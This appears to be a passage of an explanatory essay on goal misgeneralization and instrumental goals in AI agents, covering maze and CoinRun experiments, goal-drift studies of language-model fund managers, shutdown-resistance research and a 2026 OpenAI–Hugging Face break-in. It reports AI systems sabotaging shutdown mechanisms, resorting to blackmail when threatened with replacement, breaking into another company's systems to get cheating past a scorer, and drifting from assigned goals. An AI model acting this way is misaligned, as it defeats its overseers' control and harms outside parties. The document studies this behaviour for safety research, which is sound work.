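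To distinguish these failures formally, they compare how probable an agent's path would be under two assumptions: that it was heading for some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule about whatever was in front of it. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of belonging to a goal-directed agent. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so in their main experiments they judged the agents by watching what they did.

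### Keys and chests

In the experiment closest to our question, an agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It gets no reward for picking up a key. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key is used up and the agent gets a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The keys limited how many chests the agent could open, so every key was worth fetching. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The rule for earning rewards stayed the same.

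The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys it was carrying, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those pictures, leaving chests unopened. Hoarding keys also reduced the agent's discounted reward, because the discount factor used in training, 0.999 per step, makes a chest worth about 10% less if the agent opens it 100 steps later.

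Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may learn this goal more easily because it comes across keys more often than it earns a reward. The evolved taste for sugar is similar, since it gives people something to pursue long before any effect on how many descendants they have.

The agent may have hoarded keys only because it was relying on an outdated estimate of what a key is worth, and not because it wanted keys for their own sake. It had stopped learning by the time of the test, so it couldn't correct the estimate, like the program that would keep walking through two rooms after its reward had gone. An agent that could count the remaining chests and recalculate a key's worth would stop hoarding if its only problem was an outdated estimate, but would carry on if its goal was to have keys.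 The experiment didn't include such an agent. Langosco and colleagues also accept that other goals might explain what they saw, and they don't report how often the agent hoarded.

### Mazes that separate the two goals

One remedy is to include some training mazes in which hoarding keys is a mistake. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task to find out how many are needed. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, agents still learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests.

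In CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to a coin, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at reaching it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

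Including a small share of unusual mazes in training may not help, because training is never perfect. Suppose the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the mazes separate the two goals. An agent that does perfectly in all the others and gets nothing in these will average at most 0.01 less than the best agent. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this agent. The loss becomes large only when people use the agent in places with many keys.

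Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing mazes by regret:

regret in a maze = best possible reward there − reward the agent gets there

A second program looks for mazes with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the agent hoards keys, it keeps getting mazes in which hoarding reduces its reward. If training gets an agent's worst-case regret close to the minimum, the agent will provably do nearly as well as possible in any mixture of the available mazes.

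The second program needs a value for the best possible reward in each maze, which can be estimated as the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. But with so few chests, an agent rarely opens all three by luck, so the estimate is too low and so is the calculated regret. The program then neglects the mazes the agent needs. With this estimate, one of the regret-based methods did worse on keys and chests than standard training. When the researchers calculated the best reward exactly, the same method worked well at every nonzero share of unusual mazes they tested, down to one in 100,000.

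Even the exact calculation helps only if trainers can produce the unusual cases and reward them correctly. In a maze, they can do this by changing two numbers, but for an agent that runs a company's accounts, they may not foresee the situations in which the means no longer leads to the end.

### Goal drift over a long task

Language-model agents usually get their goals in words at the start of a task. They can lose track of those goals during the task, without further training. Researchers call this goal drift. They particularly worry about intrinsification, in which an AI system permanently adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money.

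Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for early signs of a means becoming an end by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent the goal of keeping emissions low, but told it to maximize profits first, until the fund's assets passed a threshold. The agent had to check the assets with a tool, notice when they passed the threshold, and return to its original goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers then watched the agent for ten more.

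Two scores measure drift. Drift through action is how much less of its budget the agent put into low-emission stocks than in a run with no profit phase. If the shares were 60% with the profit phase and 80% without it, the score would be 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much more of the agent's portfolio was still in high-emission stocks at the end than in the run with no profit phase.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs and only a little through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also drifted. All four models did worse after longer profit phases and were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

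Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents had forgotten distant instructions by replacing the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the unit of text a model reads. Drift usually fell a lot, so distance alone probably isn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense. The more replies they replaced, the more the agent failed to do its job afterwards, which suggests that it was copying its earlier behaviour. But most of the correlations between this failure and the original drift weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

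If agents drift because they copy their past decisions, the drift is more like the rat's habit of pressing a lever than a new desire for profit. The agents that drifted more also tended to name the wrong goal when the researchers asked what their goal was. That could be a sign of a new goal, but an agent that copies its past decisions may also use them to describe its goal.

Another test had no profit phase, but news and emails pushed the agent away from its assigned goal. All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Adding that it was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. However, similarly strong wording didn't prevent drift after a long profit phase, when agents had to stop what they had been doing.

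### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. None of them drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal, and had them take over for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. Versions that reasoned at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

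In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 quarters minimizing emissions as a temporary goal, then another ten supposedly pursuing profit. Most of the newer models recognized that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly. But they kept the old low-emission stocks, although their instructions were to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently fully corrected the portfolio within ten quarters.

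An agent's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned first usually switched to the new goal.

The ability to rank instructions doesn't explain much of why some models resisted drift better than others. The researchers tested this ability by giving the agents one goal in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, and a contrary goal in a message from the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. But Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, although it had switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt fairly well but was still prone to drift.

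Menon and colleagues also tested models in a hospital emergency room scenario, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from inherited drift much better there than when managing a fund, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. The scores only measure whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal, and many people would prefer a hospital agent that drifted toward treating the sickest first.

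In these experiments, agents chose between two goals, and each choice had a fairly clear right answer. Menon and colleagues ran most of theirs only ten times, or five in the hospital scenario, and a model's results often varied a lot between runs. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) used more realistic tasks, in which agents wrote software while keeping to a constraint in their instructions. The agents violated some constraints much more readily than others, which the paper attributes to how well the constraint fits the model's values, pressure to break it, and how much context has accumulated. If the model's values do play a part, copying can't be the whole explanation.

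### Why a model might resist being switched off

Survival is the standard example of a subgoal that serves many ends, and researchers have tested whether language models resist being shut down while working on an assigned task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the AI safety group Palisade Research, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

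There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Reasoning from the task.** The model works out that it can't finish if someone switches it off.
- **A drive acquired in training.** Staying on helped with so many training tasks that the model now seeks to stay on even when it has nothing left to do.
- **Unclear instructions.** The user has asked for both the task and the shutdown, and the model doesn't know which matters more.

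Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tried to separate the two explanations in its title. In its version of Palisade's test, a model requests maths problems one at a time and has to submit all the answers at the end. When it receives the third problem, it also learns that its next request will shut it down, so obeying means leaving the task unfinished.

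Gemini 2.5 Pro made the next request immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This figure exaggerates its resistance, because the study counted any other action as a failure to comply, including saving its work or submitting early. When its instructions included a warning that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. The researchers then changed the test in ways that should affect the three explanations differently.

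| Change | Reasoning from the task | Acquired drive | Unclear instructions | Gemini's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Comply | May resist | Comply | 100% |
| Instructions put shutdown above the task | Comply, if the model cares enough about obeying | May resist | Comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | No change | Resist more | No change | 100% |

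OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in all three versions, over 500 runs each. The control in the first row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because the model had finished its task and still let itself be switched off. The study doesn't rule out a weak drive. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, 1,000 runs would still have about a one in 20 chance of showing no resistance. The models may also have detected that nothing was at stake. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply and had not been given a warning, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% in the smaller number of failures after a warning.

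Wording made a large difference. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's report on the variations it tested, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't eliminate it. One version told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's prompts in their own test and found them less effective than their own. One clear sentence therefore can't be relied on to solve the problem.

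A critic in the comments on Google DeepMind's study argues that the explanations are compatible. The model may infer that staying on would help with its task but give explicit instructions higher priority. If so, developers can suppress this behaviour with a sentence in the prompt, but they can't list every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the study's researchers replies that the results show only narrow reasoning from a specific task, not a general tendency to stay on. The critic answers that the worry only ever depended on narrow reasoning.

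Both seem partly right. The experiment gives little evidence that these models want survival for its own sake. But an agent that runs a business for years would always have unfinished work, and so a narrow reason to stay on.

It is harder to tell whether a model resists because it is reasoning from its task or because its instructions are unclear, since ranking the instructions clearly also changes what the model has been asked to do. Researchers could keep the instructions ambiguous but tell the model that another copy will finish the maths problems. A model that resists only to get the problems solved should then comply, but one that is confused about which instruction matters more may still hesitate.

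In experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, models in fictional workplaces sometimes resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, and explicit warnings didn't always stop them. This is better evidence for a survival drive, though a model might also have been protecting work it thought its role required.

### The OpenAI agents and the scorer

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the conclusions of three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

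In METR's view, as summarized in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, explains that they had found a general way to cheat and were trying to get the scorer to accept it. So the agents broke in to learn how the scorer worked, which would help them get their cheating past it and get a high score.

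This chain looks like reasoning from an assigned goal, but it doesn't explain how the agents came to have the goal at the top. The people running the test presumably wanted the score only as a measure of the agents' skill. The agents may have pursued the score because they were instructed to. They may also have acquired the goal in training, as the maze agent came to collect keys. If passing an automatic check and doing the work properly nearly always go together in training, an agent can learn to make passing the check its goal.

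An investigation after the event can't separate these possibilities the way Google DeepMind's controls could. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents the same task, safely isolated, and telling some of them that nobody will use the score. If those agents still put effort into understanding the scorer, the immediate instruction to score well can't be the whole explanation. The evidence about motives is also imperfect, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

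### Clean and messy goals

There may be no definite answer to which goal such an agent has. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith contrasts two ways an AI system could be organised. A cleanly goal-directed system has something like a slot that holds its goal, and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations set off, so it is hard to say which parts are terminal goals, which are instrumental goals and which are skills or beliefs.

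Carlsmith thinks most systems will fall somewhere in between, as people do. A person can plan an unfamiliar task from scratch, but can also take a cookie just because he walked past the jar. Flexible planning helps in a wide range of situations, while rules of thumb are quicker in familiar ones. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but do badly after moving to cryptocurrencies.

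If a system is clean, retraining that changes the goal in the slot should redirect all its skills at once. If it is messy, retraining it towards a new goal may require changing many habits and patterns of attention, and some old behaviour may survive.

They also disagree about how well an agent can do a job that it values only as a means. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work itself. Bob would probably do the job worse, because his compassion would affect how he handles the animals. A clean system would do the job equally well for either reason. People can sometimes do this too, since spies often do well in governments they despise.

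Some of the experiments above bear on this contrast, though they were designed to answer other questions. In CoinRun, the agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The value component gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, but the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two components had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, which fits poorly with the idea of a single slot. The language models that named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks also seem to fit it poorly. But the CoinRun agent was a small program that reacted directly to what was on the screen, and more capable planners could be organised differently.

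*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, discusses how more capable AI systems might behave, such as one that can carry out a six-month research project. One participant thinks such a system could do the research by combining learned habits, without considering every possible route to its goal. It might know how to take over someone else's computers but never consider doing it. The other replies that original research constantly requires noticing what one lacks and finding a way to get it. An agent that had learned to do this across thousands of problems would probably seek computing power the same way. He suspects that more than ten parts of any original project would be further from the agent's training than taking the computers.

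They don't settle the matter, partly because neither gives an exact way to measure distance from training. An experimenter could start by giving agents research tasks in a sealed test environment, with too little computing power and a forbidden source of more within reach, and varying how similar the situation is to anything the agents have met before.

### How scattered goals might combine

Richard Ngo has suggested that a messy collection of goals might become more orderly through a process he calls value systematization. An agent that starts with many narrow goals comes to see them as examples of a simpler, broader goal, and then lets that broader goal guide it.

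Someone might keep promises, pay her debts and return lost wallets, each for its own sake. She later decides that honesty is what she cares about in all three cases. She then begins to feel bad about white lies, which none of her earlier goals covered. She may also give up an old goal that conflicts with honesty, such as covering for her brother when he skips work.

If the maze agent could reflect on its behaviour, its goal of collecting keys might change. It might come to treat collecting keys as one case of gathering useful things, and start gathering other things too. Or it might recognize that keys are for opening chests, and stop hoarding them. The idea alone doesn't determine which would happen, because keys fit both descriptions. Ngo thinks the outcome depends on a trade-off between having simple goals and preserving the ones the agent already has.

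The experiments on drift and shutdown don't test this, because the researchers gave the agents their goals in words and didn't look for new goals that unified old ones. Researchers could test it directly by training a model on several narrow preferences that fit one principle, plus an exception to it. They would measthe model's choices in new cases, give it time to reason about its preferences, and measure again. If Ngo is right, the model will apply the principle more widely after reflecting and will tend to abandon the exception. Measuring beforehand is essential, because the model might have learned the broad principle during the original training. A comparison group should spend the same amount of time reasoning about something else.

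If a model changed its answers to questions but still acted on the old preferences, it would only have learned a tidier description of itself. The researchers should therefore also give it tasks in which following the principle has a disadvantage, such as extra work or a lower score.
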